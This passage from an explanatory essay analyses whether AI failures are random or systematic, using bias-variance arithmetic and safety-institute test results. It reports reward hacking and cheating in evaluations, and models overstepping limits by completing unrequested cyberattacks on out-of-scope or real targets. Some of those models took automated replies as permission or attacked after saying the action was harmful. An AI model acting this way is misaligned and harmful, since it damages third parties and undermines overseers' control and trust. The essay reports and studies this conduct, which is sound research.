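|---|---|---|---|
| Bias from missing the training objective | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bias from a wrong training objective | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared total bias | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |

If a system has the wrong objective, its error-incoherence falls to zero as it improves. The perfect system has the lowest error of the three, but all its remaining failures are systematic.

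The two kinds of bias can also cancel out. A less skillful system might never discover that it can close complaints unread, so it has to answer them. It falls short of the training objective in a way that happens to help customers, and a more skillful version could serve them worse.

Hägele and colleagues give more weight to research on reward hacking because, if advanced systems rarely acquire a steady wrong goal by accident, the steady wrong goals that remain will mostly be ones that developers have rewarded by mistake. There is already some evidence of related behavior. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity capabilities.

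Hägele and colleagues draw a somewhat different lesson in their ethics statement, where they call for more attention to unpredictable accidents and less exclusive concern with coherent malicious behavior. Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it needs no malice, yet a model that has found a flaw in its reward will tend to exploit it again. Anyone deciding where to put research effort would first have to judge how often developers choose the wrong objective.

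### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

One participant in the debate argued more modestly that if advanced models' failures are mostly random, this would count against one worry held by Yudkowsky and others. They worry that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. In that case its failures should be consistent, like those of an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of going after a coin.

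Its force depends on how much more likely random failures are if the worry is mistaken. Suppose someone begins by giving the worry a 50 percent chance of being right. They would expect mostly random failures with a probability of 20 percent if it is right and 60 percent if it is wrong. After seeing mostly random failures, they should lower the chance that the worry is right to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 percent.

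If they had put the chance of random failures at 50 percent even if the worry was right, their estimate would have fallen only slightly, to 45 percent. The participant thought the existing experiments were extremely weak evidence, which fits the second calculation better.

A capable model might also pick a different goal in each run. The participant thought this would be unstable, because a system that forgot yesterday's goal would undo its own work. That seems right for a system that works on one project for years. But a language model that took on a different persona in each conversation could competently pursue a goal in every run and still fail differently from run to run.

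RobertM wasn't persuaded. He expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, has no firm view on which will fall faster, and thinks a deceptive system is possible either way.

### Unrequested attacks in AISI's tests

In September 2026, AISI published results that show the ratio is a poor measure of danger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave OpenAI models a simulated cybersecurity test and switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The tests came two months after Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed a real breach by OpenAI agents.

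If each attack counts as a failure, the pass/fail arithmetic gives these results:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a completed attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Squared bias | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| Variance | 0.207 | 0.059 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.71 | 0.94 |

GPT-6 Astra did more harm than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test and its failures were more consistent, but both models score as mostly incoherent. A single rerun would probably not repeat either model's attack, but one attack can be enough to harm the target. In ten independent runs, the chance of at least one completed attack would be about 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

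The calculation treats all of a model's runs as repeats of one task. If GPT-6 Astra had always attacked in some scenarios and never in others, its error-incoherence would be 0, even with the same overall attack rate.

An attack of this kind also takes a series of steps toward one goal, so a model can vary between runs and still follow a coherent plan within a run. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack.

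AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The result also covers only one kind of misconduct. According to OpenAI, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across its evaluations as a whole.

A real incident shows how much error-incoherence depends on where a rerun begins. AISI (2026) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. If we treat the models as a single system, its error-incoherence is 112 ÷ 122 = 0.92. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later replayed the transcript from a particular point,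 and Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. An unusual series of events may have brought Mythos 5 to that point, but its error-incoherence from there was only 0.17, so what it did next was largely predictable.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that when AISI's researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks didn't fall. The model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. AISI found such biased reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability made failures more random.

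Mythos 5's actions were also inconsistent with its stated judgment. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, it answered yes, then attacked anyway. If it had acted consistently with that answer, it would have stopped.
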